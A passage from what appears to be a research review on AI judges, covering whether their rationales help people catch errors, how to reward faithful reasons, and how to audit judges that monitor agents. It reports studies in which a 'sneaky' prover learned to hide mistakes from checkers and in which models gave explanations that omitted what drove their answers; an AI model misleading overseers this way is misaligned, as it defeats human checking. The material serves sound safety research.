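The model's explanations improved the results in both columns, so they did more than persuade people. People with explanations also did better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time, but they left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

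The gain in accuracy is large, but the evidence on recovery is weaker. With 20 people and four wrong answers each, the recovery rates of 47.5% and 27.5% correspond to 38 and 22 recoveries out of 80. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy. One may be a copying error, so it is unclear whether the recovery result is statistically significant.

The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people infer the missing panel of a pattern. Recovery was lowest with a language model's explanation (16.2%) and highest with probabilities (37.5%), although the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance. In a separate experiment with 27 people, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the AI's answer appeared and stayed about the same (48.8%) when an explanation followed, but people's confidence rose only after the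 explanation.

One likely reason for the difference is that readers can check an LSAT explanation against the passage, which contains everything they need. If an explanation says "the argument assumes that all members voted", they can find the relevant sentence and see whether it supports this. If the AI has misread the passage, the explanation may show where. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) offers some support for this view. It reports that AI suggestions improve people's judgment when they make checking easier, for example by narrowing a long text down to one hypothesis.

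But having the material in view isn't enough. Readers could see the visual puzzles too, but they had to translate a verbal description back into shapes before they could check it. And the experts' LSAT explanations helped less than the model's, although readers of both could consult the same passages.

How much an explanation helps also depends on what the reader knows. It helps most when a reader couldn't easily find the answer alone but can check a reason once someone points it out. The mathematics students could already judge most answers, and the people rating common-sense answers needed no help. The participants in Palod and colleagues' study, by contrast, could follow some of the physics but often couldn't confirm it. This account fits the results, but none of these experiments tested it directly, and they used different models and participants. A direct test would keep the questions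 and explanations the same and vary whether readers could see the passage.

### When the AI's answer is a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied people reviewing an AI judge. The judge was a fact-checker they built to rate sentences from Gemini's responses as accurate or inaccurate. It splits each sentence into claims, searches the web, selects verbatim quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. On 1,918 sentences, it agreed with trained fact-checkers' labels 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary human rater.

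The researchers then looked at the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. Here it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people without help did better. Separate groups of raters received different parts of its output:

- **Search results and quotations only.** When the AI's undisclosed verdict was right, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be chance.
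- **Quotations, reasoning and verdict.** People reached 86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out.
- **Two opposing cases.** One output argued that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This neither helped when the AI was right nor did harm when it was wrong.

Quotations were the only form of help that improved judgments in one case without worsening them in the other. This is probably because an AI fact-checker can find good evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Readers who see only the quotations can draw a different conclusion, but reading the AI's reasoning as well gives them an argument for the wrong one. Quotations can also mislead if the AI selects them one-sidedly. Jain and colleagues sorted cases by whether the final verdict was right, not by whether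 the evidence was good, so their results don't show what happens when the evidence is bad.

Opposing cases made no measurable difference here, which is another reason for caution about two-sided arguments. Such arguments did slightly better on false trust in Palod and colleagues' small study, but they impaired people's judgment on common-sense questions.

The researchers got the best results when they kept the AI's verdict where it was confident and otherwise used the majority verdict of people who had quotations to help them. This raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help and 87.7% for the AI alone.

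The benefit of quotations did not last. The researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, and found that unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made people less accurate. As with the mathematics students, people who could do the task well had little to gain from help.

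A second study of fact-checking found that explanations made little difference when evidence was easy to access. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to review a model's true-or-false verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong. For each claim, people chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They could see two pieces of evidence with one click, and some groups also saw an explanation.

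People who read an explanation of the verdict used 76.1% of the right verdicts and 39.5% of the wrong ones, compared with 72.8% and 35.5% for people who read no explanation. The differences were not statistically significant. If they were real, they would suggest that explanations persuade people without helping them spot wrong answers. A third group read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and its results were not significantly different either.

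The explanations led people to read less of the evidence. Of those given an explanation of the verdict, 57% opened every piece of evidence, compared with 83% of those without one. Reading less did no detectable harm in this study, but it could when the explanation misdescribes the evidence, since a person who hasn't opened the evidence can't notice the error.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found signs of this drawback when people checked AI answers about a document. Retrieved passages and AI explanations both made checking more efficient without lowering overall accuracy. But people relied on the AI more when they had its explanations, and this was associated with poorer detection of its errors. Retrieved passages made them rely on it less. The study tested AI answers in general, not a judge's verdicts, but it found much the same contrast between evidence and explanation as Jain and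 colleagues' experiment.

The largest of these studies, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), mixes the two kinds of task. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. On some items, people judged another AI system, for example whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. Others were factual or reasoning questions. In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence to discourage deference.

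People corrected fewer of Sonnet's errors when they saw the candidates and rationales. Where Sonnet's answer was wrong, the majority verdict of three people was right on 36.7% of items without this help and 20.6% with it. Where Sonnet was right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the help, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. Sonnet was wrong on 347 of every 1,000 items, and people corrected about 127 of those errors without help and about 71 with it.

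Offering alternatives didn't prevent this. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test of deception and 16% on a test about human values. The share of detailed plans for unsafe actions that people judged correctly fell from 89.7% to 81.2%.

Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed to the results. On factual questions, for example, the assistant that wrote the candidates had no web search, while the version of Sonnet used for comparison did. People also saw the candidate answers and the rationales together, so the study can't show how much of the change came from the rationales. Separating their effects would require a group that saw the same candidates without rationales.

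## Training: what rewarding verdicts or reasons does to the reasons

Developers usually reward a generative reward model only for its verdict, which earns 1 if it matches the recorded preference and 0 if it doesn't. *Judging the Justification* shows why this leaves the rationale free. Let $\xi$ be a case, $r$ a rationale, $v^\star$ the right verdict and $\pi$ the probability that the judge writes something. The judge's average reward on the case is

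$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\pi(v^\star\mid\xi)=\sum_{r}\pi(r,v^\star\mid\xi)$$

The sum covers every rationale that could come before the right verdict, so shifting probability from one of these rationales to another doesn't change the total. Two judges that are each right 75% of the time both score 0.75, even if one checks facts and the other praises bullet points.

It doesn't follow that the reasons must get worse. A reward for verdicts also favours any reasoning that leads to better verdicts, so the rationale is free only to the extent that the judge can do without it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied this in a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, that learned 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut off the model's reasoning after the first $k$ of its $T$ tokens (pieces of text), forced it to answer, and compared the probability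 of its original answer, $p_k$, with the probability after the full reasoning, $p_T$:

$$\text{causal importance}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. A model whose answer is fixed before it starts to reason therefore scores close to 0.

When the researchers rewarded only the answer, causal importance fell in 19 of the 40 tasks. They also measured sufficiency, which is whether another model gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together. Sufficiency fell in 17 tasks. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a copy of the model trained to answer without reasoning did at least as well. On the other tasks, reasoning raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points. The model solved puzzles and didn't judge responses, but a judge that can usually pick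 the winner by length or style likewise has little need for reasoning.

### What happens to judges

In *R-Align*, verdict-only training clearly worsened one judge's reasons but had little effect on another's. The paper reports spurious correctness, the share of right verdicts whose rationale misses the decisive reason, before and after this training. For a judge with 14 billion parameters, it rose from 40.0% to 46.9% on HelpSteer3 and by about 9 percentage points on each of the other two datasets. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, it fell from 45.8% to 44.6% on HelpSteer3 and rose by only 1 to 2 points on the others.

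Wang and colleagues found that rationale consistency, the share of the experts' reasons that the judge recovers, fell on both of their tests, from 25.1% to 21.1% on HelpSteer3 and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. They also trained a second judge with a reward for both verdicts and reasons. The two judges' verdict rewards were almost identical throughout training, so a developer who tracked only those rewards would have missed the decline.

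Verdict-only training also changed the content of the reasons. The share that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. Vague claims became more common, such as that some code has a logical error, with no indication of where. Wang and colleagues suggest that careful checking rarely changes the reward, so the judge learns to rely on easier cues instead.

### From the judge to the model it trains

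*R-Align* shows what can happen when developers choose a judge by its accuracy. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B are within 0.6 points of each other in accuracy on all three collections, but RRM-32B's spurious correctness is 17 to 26 points higher. The researchers used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. The model wrote a response, the judge compared it with another model's response to the same prompt, and the reward was 1 for a win and −1 otherwise. Responses much longer than the other model's also got −1, which limited what the model could gain by padding.

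The reward rose steadily with both judges, but the model's average score on tests of maths, science, coding and conversation improved with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B.

*R-Align* concludes that high spurious correctness directly causes such collapses, but a comparison of two judges can't establish that. RRM-32B is more than twice as large as Qwen3-14B and was trained differently, so other differences between them could be responsible. The model in training also received only the 1 or −1, not the rationale, so bad reasons could harm it only through bad verdicts.

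A common cause seems more likely. A judge that goes by surface features will often write poor reasons, and it will also reward a model for producing more of those features. The judge can still be accurate on a fixed test, because nobody wrote the test responses to exploit it. If so, poor reasons are a useful warning sign, but training the judge to write better ones will help only if it also changes what the judge bases its verdict on.

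### Three ways to reward reasons

Wang and colleagues multiply a score for the reasons by the score for the verdict:

$$R=\underbrace{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k}P_k\,I_k}_{\text{reasons}}\times\underbrace{\mathbf{1}[v=v^\star]}_{\text{verdict}}$$

$H$ is the number of expert reasons. $I_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 if not, and $P_k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match. In the earlier recipe example, the experts' two complaints were about the nuts and the missing oven temperature. A judge that lists just those two complaints gets a score of 1. If it puts an invented complaint about salt before them, it gets (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58. If it puts the salt complaint at the end, it still gets 1, so the reward discourages false reasons only when they come before true ones.

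*R-Align* pays 1 only if the verdict is right and a meta-judge finds the decisive reason in the rationale:

$$R=\mathbf{1}[v=v^\star]\times\mathbf{1}[\text{rationale passes}]$$

The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B as the meta-judge during training because Gemini 3 Pro would have been too expensive. GPT-OSS-120B agreed well with Gemini, with F1 scores of 84 to 91 out of 100.

DeCert, the method in *Judging the Justification*, ranks judgments instead of paying for each one. For every case it collects eight judgments, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. It gives each a total of

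$$Q_{\text{total}}=\frac{O+\lambda Q}{1+\lambda},\qquad \lambda=0.5$$

where $O$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and $Q$ is the combined score for soundness, coverage and decision support. The judge first learns to imitate the best judgments. It then goes through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better text in a pair more likely and the worse text less likely. When all eight verdicts are right, DeCert pairs the best-argued judgment with the worst-argued one, provided their $Q$ scores differ by more than 0.25. About 3,000 of its 8,000 pairs are of this kind. A verdict-only method would learn nothing from them.

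The table shows each method applied to the recipe, treating the nuts as the decisive fault. The DeCert scores assume $Q$ values of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, from top to bottom.

| Judgment | Verdict only | Multiplied | Both must pass | DeCert's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, cites nuts and temperature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Right verdict, cites only nuts | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Right verdict, cites only temperature | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 |
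| Right verdict, cites only the layout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Under the multiplied reward and the pass-or-fail reward, a right verdict with the wrong reasons scores no higher than a wrong verdict. This stops rewarding lucky guesses, but it also penalizes a judge that reaches the right verdict through a valid reason missing from the reference. DeCert avoids this penalty because it needs no reference rationale, but it is still affected by the gaps in its model-written list of issues.

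All three methods include the verdict in the reward. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

### What the judges gained

Wang and colleagues compared their reward with a verdict-only reward in otherwise identical training. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, a 14-billion-parameter judge was 79.1% accurate with their reward and 70.0% with the verdict-only reward. For a 30-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 82.0% and 75.7%. The gains were 2 to 3 points on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors and resist being swayed by style.

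Rationale consistency rose from 25.1% to 37.2% on HelpSteer3, the source of the training reasons, but only from 23.9% to 25.3% on creative writing. The judge had largely learned to give the kinds of reasons HelpSteer3's experts give, and one-sided praise almost disappeared.

*R-Align* tests the effect on other models better than the comparison with RRM-32B does, because its judges start from the same two models and differ only in their training. The table shows results on HelpSteer3 and the average test score of the Qwen3-8B model that each judge trained, which was 53.9 before that training.

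| Judge | Training | Accuracy (%) | Spurious correctness (%) | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 72.9 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| 8B | Verdict only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 57.6 |
| 8B | Verdict and reasons | 73.1 | 34.6 | 59.7 |
| 14B | None | 74.1 | 40.0 | 59.1 |
| 14B | Verdict only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| 14B | Verdict and reasons | 76.3 | 29.2 | 61.7 |

At both sizes, the judge trained on reasons produced a model about 2 points better than the verdict-only judge did. Since the rest of the training was the same, this is evidence that the reward caused the difference. There is less evidence that spurious correctness itself does the harm. Verdict-only training made the 14-billion-parameter judge's reasons worse on all three collections, yet the model it trained was slightly better than before (59.4 against 59.1). The improvements were also uneven. With the 8-billion-parameter judge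 trained on reasons, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 32.0 to 26.9, lower than with the verdict-only judge.

*R-Align* also reports that the fidelity score, the share of cases with both the right verdict and the right reason, predicts the trained model's performance far better than accuracy does. The correlations are 0.92 to 0.96 for the fidelity score and 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy. Much of this difference comes from RRM-32B, which had ordinary accuracy but produced a trained model that collapsed. Among the six judges in the table, the correlations are 0.81 to 0.92 for the fidelity score and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. The fidelity score still predicts better on every collection, but six judges built from two models are a small sample.

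Wang and colleagues also used their judges to train another model. On creative writing, that model scored 69.1% when trained with the judge that had been trained on reasons, and 62.0% when trained with the verdict-only judge. On hard general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

*Judging the Justification* tests only its judges and doesn't use them to train another model. Compared with verdict-only training on the same data, DeCert raised accuracy on RM-Bench by about 3 points for both judges, built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. On JudgeBench, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose by nearly 4 points.

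The reasons also improved on a measure that DeCert didn't train on. Their score against the experts' reasons, using Wang and colleagues' formula, rose from 0.206 to 0.262 after training, but only to 0.221 without the pairs in which both verdicts were right. The share of reasons whose conclusions didn't follow from the stated premises fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. A quarter of the reasons still called a response more correct without citing any evidence.

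DeCert's Qwen3-8B judge also beat *R-Align*'s 8-billion-parameter judge by 3.4 points on both tests. This doesn't show that ranking is a better way to reward reasons, because the two judges learned from different data and DeCert's could imitate GPT-4o's judgments.

### Explanations that fit only one answer

Researchers can also reward an explanation for favouring the model's answer over the alternative. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, had models decide whether hotel and product reviews were truthful or deceptive. GPT-4 could cite a review's positive language as a sign of truthfulness or of deception, and an explanation that supports both answers can't be the whole reason for either.

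Let $q$ be the question, $a$ the model's answer, $\neg a$ the opposite answer and $e$ the explanation. Zhao and Daumé measure how much the explanation shifts the model's own odds:

$$C(e)=\log\frac{M(a\mid q,e)}{M(\neg a\mid q,e)}-\log\frac{M(a\mid q)}{M(\neg a\mid q)}$$

If the odds in favour of "truthful" are 4 to 1 without the explanation and 2 to 1 with it, the score is log 2 − log 4 = −0.69, so the explanation weakened the answer it was meant to justify. For three models from 2023 and 2024, 62% to 86% of explanations scored below zero. Some of these may be harmless, because the researchers had fine-tuned the models to answer from the review alone, and any added text might make such a model less sure.

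They then sampled dozens of explanations for each answer, paired high-scoring ones with low-scoring ones, and trained the models on the pairs with DPO. The average score rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points, although it stayed below zero in three of the six combinations of model and data.

Unlike the studies of judges, this one measured faithfulness separately. A student model learned from 10 or 20 of the first model's answers with explanations, then predicted the first model's answers to new reviews without seeing explanations for them. Students that learned from the consistency-trained explanations scored 1.5 to 9.7 F1 points higher (on a scale of 0 to 100) than students that learned from the original ones.

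That is encouraging, but the models being predicted were about 94% accurate, so anything that taught the students to spot fake reviews would also help them predict the models' answers. Hong and Roth found that about three quarters of such a benefit could come from information about the task. Zhao and Daumé didn't test whether another model's explanations would have helped the students just as much.

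### Provers and verifiers

An older line of work rewards text for being easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), researchers at OpenAI trained a large model, the prover, to solve school maths problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether its solutions were right. The prover received the highest reward for convincing the verifier with a correct solution when it played a "helpful" role, and with a wrong solution when it played a "sneaky" one. In every round, the researchers retrained the verifier on solutions from both roles, so that it learned to spot the sneaky prover's misleading solutions.

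Over the course of training, people checking solutions under time pressure became more accurate on the helpful prover's work but less accurate on the sneaky prover's, so the same process also produced a model that was better at hiding mistakes. The helpful prover lost accuracy in exchange for clarity, solving about 60% of the problems, while a model trained only for correct answers solved about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

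Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the tax by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, and it loses reward for making a wrong answer especially convincing. The translator's answers were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for a single prover. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single prover had no space to reason before writing its proof, which may account for some of the gap. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

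Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the solver's answer. It may still be unfaithful in the sense used for rationales, because the translator writes a justification for an answer that another model has already reached. Kirchner and colleagues state that legibility does not take into account how the prover reasoned. This may be acceptable for a maths problem, since a valid proof establishes the answer however the model found it. A judge's preference between two essays can rarely be proved correct, so it matters more what else might have influenced the choice.

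### Good reasons that do no work

The main objection to rewarding reasons is that a judge may learn to write good ones without using them to reach its verdict. The reward schemes of Wang and colleagues, *R-Align* and DeCert all score the text of the rationale, so a judge could score well even if something else had decided its verdict.

The reward can even penalise honesty. Suppose a judge prefers the better recipe partly because its label names a famous chef. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, the judge scores 0.58 if it lists the chef first and then the experts' two reasons, but 1 if it lists only the experts' reasons.

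*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) shows that this can happen, although in models that answer questions. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone with a given profession, such as a toolmaker, with "his" or "her". It was told not to rely on stereotypes about professions. The researchers called an explanation unfaithful if the model chose the stereotypical pronoun, switched when "person" replaced the profession, and never mentioned the profession's influence. The share of unfaithful explanations rose from 13.7% before preference training to 20.8% after training with a reward model that was given only the text.

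With a different reward model, the figure hardly changed (13.2%), so rewarding text doesn't always make explanations less faithful. To give the reward model more information, the researchers also reran each question without the profession. If the answer changed, they added a note about this bias to the response before the reward model scored it. This lowered the 20.8% to 10.7% or 12.3%, depending on the rule for adding the note. The notes helped much less in a second experiment, where the model was not supposed to look at the solution to a maths problem.

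Ferreira and colleagues' remedy would suit judges, because author labels are easy to swap, but it works only for influences the developers have thought of.

The best reply to the objection is that training judges on reasons has also made their verdicts more accurate on separate tests. The judges trained better models too, even though those models saw only the verdicts. In *Judging the Justification*, adding the pairs of right verdicts to verdict-only training raised the share of RM-Bench cases judged correctly in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9%. Position, a hidden cause that rationales rarely mention, therefore seems to have lost some of its influence, although no part of the training rewarded the judge for ignoring the order.

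The researchers also edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important fact. After DeCert training, the Llama judge's rationales were less generic and reflected the responses more closely. The judge updated its assessment of the changed fact in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%, and repeated a claim that was no longer true in 11.1%, down from 34.0%.

None of this shows that the judge uses its reasons. Better feedback could improve the verdict and the rationale separately. The editing test changes a response and looks at the rationale, so a judge could pass it even if the rationale had no effect on the verdict. *Judging the Justification* says that its results don't establish faithfulness. Still, the judge also became less sensitive to order, which weakens the objection because better writing alone wouldn't explain that change.

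### An experiment that would decide

Yu and colleagues show that researchers can train for dependence directly. They added a reward for causal importance or sufficiency to the reward for a right answer:

$$R=R_{\text{answer}}+\alpha\,\text{sufficiency}\qquad\text{or}\qquad R=R_{\text{answer}}+\beta\,\text{causal importance}$$

Rewarding either property generally raised both and left accuracy about the same. On eight tasks where the model's reasoning had barely affected its answers, 64 worked examples of good reasoning before the usual training also raised causal importance, from about 0.05 to about 0.4.

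But a measure becomes weaker evidence once developers reward it. A model could raise the measured causal importance of its reasons by holding back its answer until the last line. And even when a verdict does depend on the written reasons, they may not disclose everything that influenced it, as the example of the law professor's label showed.

A decisive experiment would therefore use tests that played no part in training. Researchers would train two copies of one judge on the same cases, rewarding one for verdicts only and the other for both verdicts and reasons. They would then add author labels, which were absent from training, and swap them. For each copy, they would count how many more verdicts flipped after the swap than when the same test was repeated unchanged, and how many rationales for the flipped verdicts mentioned the label.

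To test whether the judge's verdict depends on its rationale, they would replace each rationale with an argument for the other response. They would use pairs of equally good responses, so that the judge has no good reason to reject the argument.

If the copy trained on reasons flipped less often, or mentioned the label more often when it did flip, the training would have changed more than its writing. If its rationales scored higher but it flipped just as often, mentioned the label no more and followed the replaced arguments no more closely, the objection would be right. A judge could also follow its written reasons more closely and still leave out the label; its reasons would then be real but incomplete. DeCert's results with swapped responses come closest to this experiment, but they show only how often the order changed the verdict, not whether the rationales mentioned the order.

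## Auditing: using reasons to check a judge

In an audit of an AI judge, a person or another model rechecks a sample of the judge's verdicts to find out how often it is wrong and why. The hope that written reasons would help comes from research on critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone, including flaws planted by writers trying to mislead them. The researchers also found signs that the models could detect flaws they left out of their critiques.

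OpenAI followed this with CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on these examples. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

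Both models were used to find faults. An AI judge's rationale also points out faults when the judge rejects something, but when the judge approves, the rationale gives reasons in the work's favour. These studies don't show that reading such reasons helps people find faults. Later results are mixed even for help that isn't one-sided. In the large study by Shi and colleagues, for example, people corrected fewer of a model's errors when they saw its candidate answers and reasons. An audit should therefore measure whether rationales help the people reading them find errors.

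### Drawing the sample

The sample has to include verdicts of every kind, because a judge's worst errors may be among the cases it passed. Suppose a judge reviews 10,000 actions by an agent, blocks 200 and allows 9,800. An auditor checks 100 of the blocked actions and finds that 20 were harmless, then checks 400 of the allowed ones and finds 4 violations. To estimate the total number of errors, the auditor scales up each group separately:

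$$\text{estimated errors}=\sum_h N_h\,\frac{e_h}{n_h}$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of verdicts in group $h$, $n_h$ the number checked and $e_h$ the number of errors found. The estimates are 200 × 20/100 = 40 false alarms and 9,800 × 4/400 = 98 missed violations. The judge therefore caught about 160 of 258 violations, or 62%. An auditor who checked only the blocked actions would have learned that the judge was right about 80% of them, but nothing about the violations it missed. Counsel also leaves missed violations unmeasured.

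Measuring how often a judge makes rare errors requires a large sample. The auditor found four violations in 400 allowed actions, which is consistent with about 40 to 250 missed violations in total. Even if the auditor had found none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 400, which would mean 74 missed violations.

Auditors may also want to pick out difficult cases, where errors are more common, but they can't use those cases to estimate the overall error rate. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) at Netflix test AI judges that check short texts telling viewers why the service recommends a title. Their test set began with roughly 900 human-labelled explanations. Some came from the system that generates the explanations, before it was fully integrated into the service, and others were written by experts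 or models to be difficult. About 54% were failures, far more than among the explanations the system normally generates. Kong and colleagues state that their results on this set measure the judges' agreement with people, not the rate of defects in what viewers see.

### Reading the case before the reasons

The auditor should first give the second reader only the material the judge was supposed to consider, without the judge's verdict, its rationale or any labels that shouldn't affect the decision. The reader records a verdict, a reason and a level of confidence, then sees the judge's rationale and records all three again. The auditor keeps the first verdict on file even if the reader changes it.

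One reason for this order is that explanations can make readers more likely to accept a judge's verdict without making them better at spotting errors, as several of the earlier experiments found. Another is that a rationale draws readers' attention to the points it mentions. Suppose a judge approves the summary of a contract and writes that it gets the parties, the dates and the price right. A reader who begins with the rationale checks those three points and finds them correct, while one who begins with the contract is more likely to notice that the summary leaves out the cancellation penalty.

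The first verdict also shows which errors the reader found without the rationale. However, people may be reluctant to change a verdict once they have committed to it, so the second verdict may understate the rationale's influence. To avoid this bias, the auditor can randomly give some readers the rationale from the start and others only the case.

### What the reader finds and misses

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 verdicts, 100 are wrong. A reader who sees no rationales flags 40% of the wrong verdicts (40) and 10% of the right ones (90), for a total of 130 flags, and misses 60 errors. The table compares these results with those under three invented effects of adding the rationale.

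| What the reader sees | Wrong verdicts flagged | Right verdicts flagged | All flags | Share deserved | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 40 | 90 | 130 | 31% | 60 |
| A rationale that exposes errors | 70 | 90 | 160 | 44% | 30 |
| A rationale that persuades | 20 | 45 | 65 | 31% | 80 |
| A rationale that arouses suspicion | 60 | 270 | 330 | 18% | 40 |

With the persuasive rationale, the number of unnoticed errors rises from 60 to 80. The rationale could still easily pass for an improvement, because the auditor has half as many flags to investigate and the same share of them are justified.

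An auditor could check a sample of the verdicts the reader accepted to find out whether the rationale makes the reader miss more errors. This would be slow, because the error rate among accepted verdicts rises only from 6.9% (60 of 870) without the rationale to 8.6% (80 of 935) with it. It is quicker to plant 100 verdicts known to be wrong. The reader should catch about 40 of them without the rationale and about 20 with it, a difference too large to attribute to chance. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the judge's own.

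The same reader becomes less useful as the judge improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 verdicts are wrong, the reader without rationales flags 4 of them, along with 99 correct verdicts. More than 95% of the flags are then false alarms, although the reader is as skilled as before.

### From disagreement to correction

The auditor next compares the reader's verdicts with the judge's. A simple percentage can mislead when most verdicts are the same. Suppose the judge and the reader each pass 90 of 100 responses, and they agree on 84. If each had passed 90% at random, they would still agree on 82% on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

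$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.84-0.82}{1-0.82}=0.11$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The low score fits the details, because the judge and the reader agree on only 2 of the 10 responses that the judge failed.

A disagreement shows only that at least one side is wrong or that the instructions are unclear. In the example of 1,000 verdicts, 90 of the 130 flags are the reader's mistakes, so a developer who retrained the judge to match the reader would add more errors than they fixed. Someone with more skill or better evidence has to settle each disagreement. They should also check some cases where the reader and the judge agree, since both may be wrong.

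The rationale is more useful at this stage than during the first reading. Suppose a judge fails a film description for "revealing the plot" because it mentions that the hero is a widower, but the reader passes it. The rationale shows that they disagree about what counts as revealing the plot, so the developer should probably clarify the rule. If the judge had instead written that the description names the murderer when it doesn't, the judge would have misread the description. Kong and colleagues note that a judge's rationale can expose an ambiguous rule.

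Depending on the cause, the developer may rewrite a rule, train the judge on new examples or have people judge a certain type of case. The developer should then test the corrected judge on cases that were not used to correct it, and rerun earlier verdicts that the fault could have affected, especially if they were used as rewards to train another model.

### People or models as second readers

Paying people to read every rationale is expensive. Kong and colleagues' system generates hundreds of thousands of explanations a week during experiments, and people rate about 300. The earlier study of visual persuasion paid 2 cents per rationale for a model and 60 cents for a person. At those prices, a model could read 1,000 rationales for $20. If it flagged 130, people could read those and one in ten of the 870 it accepted for about $130. The total would be about $150, compared with $600 for having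 people read everything. However, the sample of accepted verdicts is small, so the estimate of missed errors would be imprecise. If people found 6 errors in those 87 verdicts, the model could have missed anywhere from about 30 to 125 among the 870.

How well people audit depends on the task. Ordinary raters would have been poor auditors of Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker, except on the sentences where it was least confident. People also get tired, as the falling refusal rate in Anthropic's permission experiment suggests. Better tools may help with long records. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, released Transect, which it describes as a tool for following an agent's work, choosing what to investigate and checking interpretations against the transcript.

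A human reader's main advantage is independence, because people are less likely to make the same mistakes as the judge than a similar model is. They lose that advantage if they read the judge's argument first and adopt it.

### Meta-judges as auditors

A meta-judge assesses a judge's work using the original request, the response, and the judge's verdict and rationale. Silva and colleagues describe several arrangements. A meta-judge can score each judgment against a rubric and discard those below a threshold, compare two judgments and choose the better one, or combine several into a new verdict. Several models can also share the role by averaging their scores, voting or discussing the case.

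One such system, by Li and colleagues (2025), improved precision on JudgeBench by more than 15%, according to Silva and colleagues. Precision covers only the judgments the system keeps. If a judge is right on 70 of 100 cases, and a meta-judge keeps 40 of its judgments, 36 of them right, precision rises from 70% to 90%. But 60 cases no longer have a verdict, including 34 the judge got right. This works well for selecting training examples but poorly when every case needs a verdict.

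Meta-judges can be biased too. In Meta-Rewarding, by Wu and colleagues (2025), the same model writes answers, judges them and then compares its judgments. Silva and colleagues report in their survey that the researchers had to correct the meta-judge's bias towards longer judgments and towards judgments shown in a particular position. The survey also describes a study by Ma and colleagues (2025) in which meta-judges were about as resistant to bias as single judges, and only modestly better on position bias.

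Kong and colleagues give their meta-judge an easier job. When a person and a judge have both rejected an explanation, it compares their reasons and decides whether they agree. The researchers then calculate

$$RA_{\text{neg}}=\frac{\text{rejected by both, for the same reason}}{\text{all explanations rejected by people}}$$

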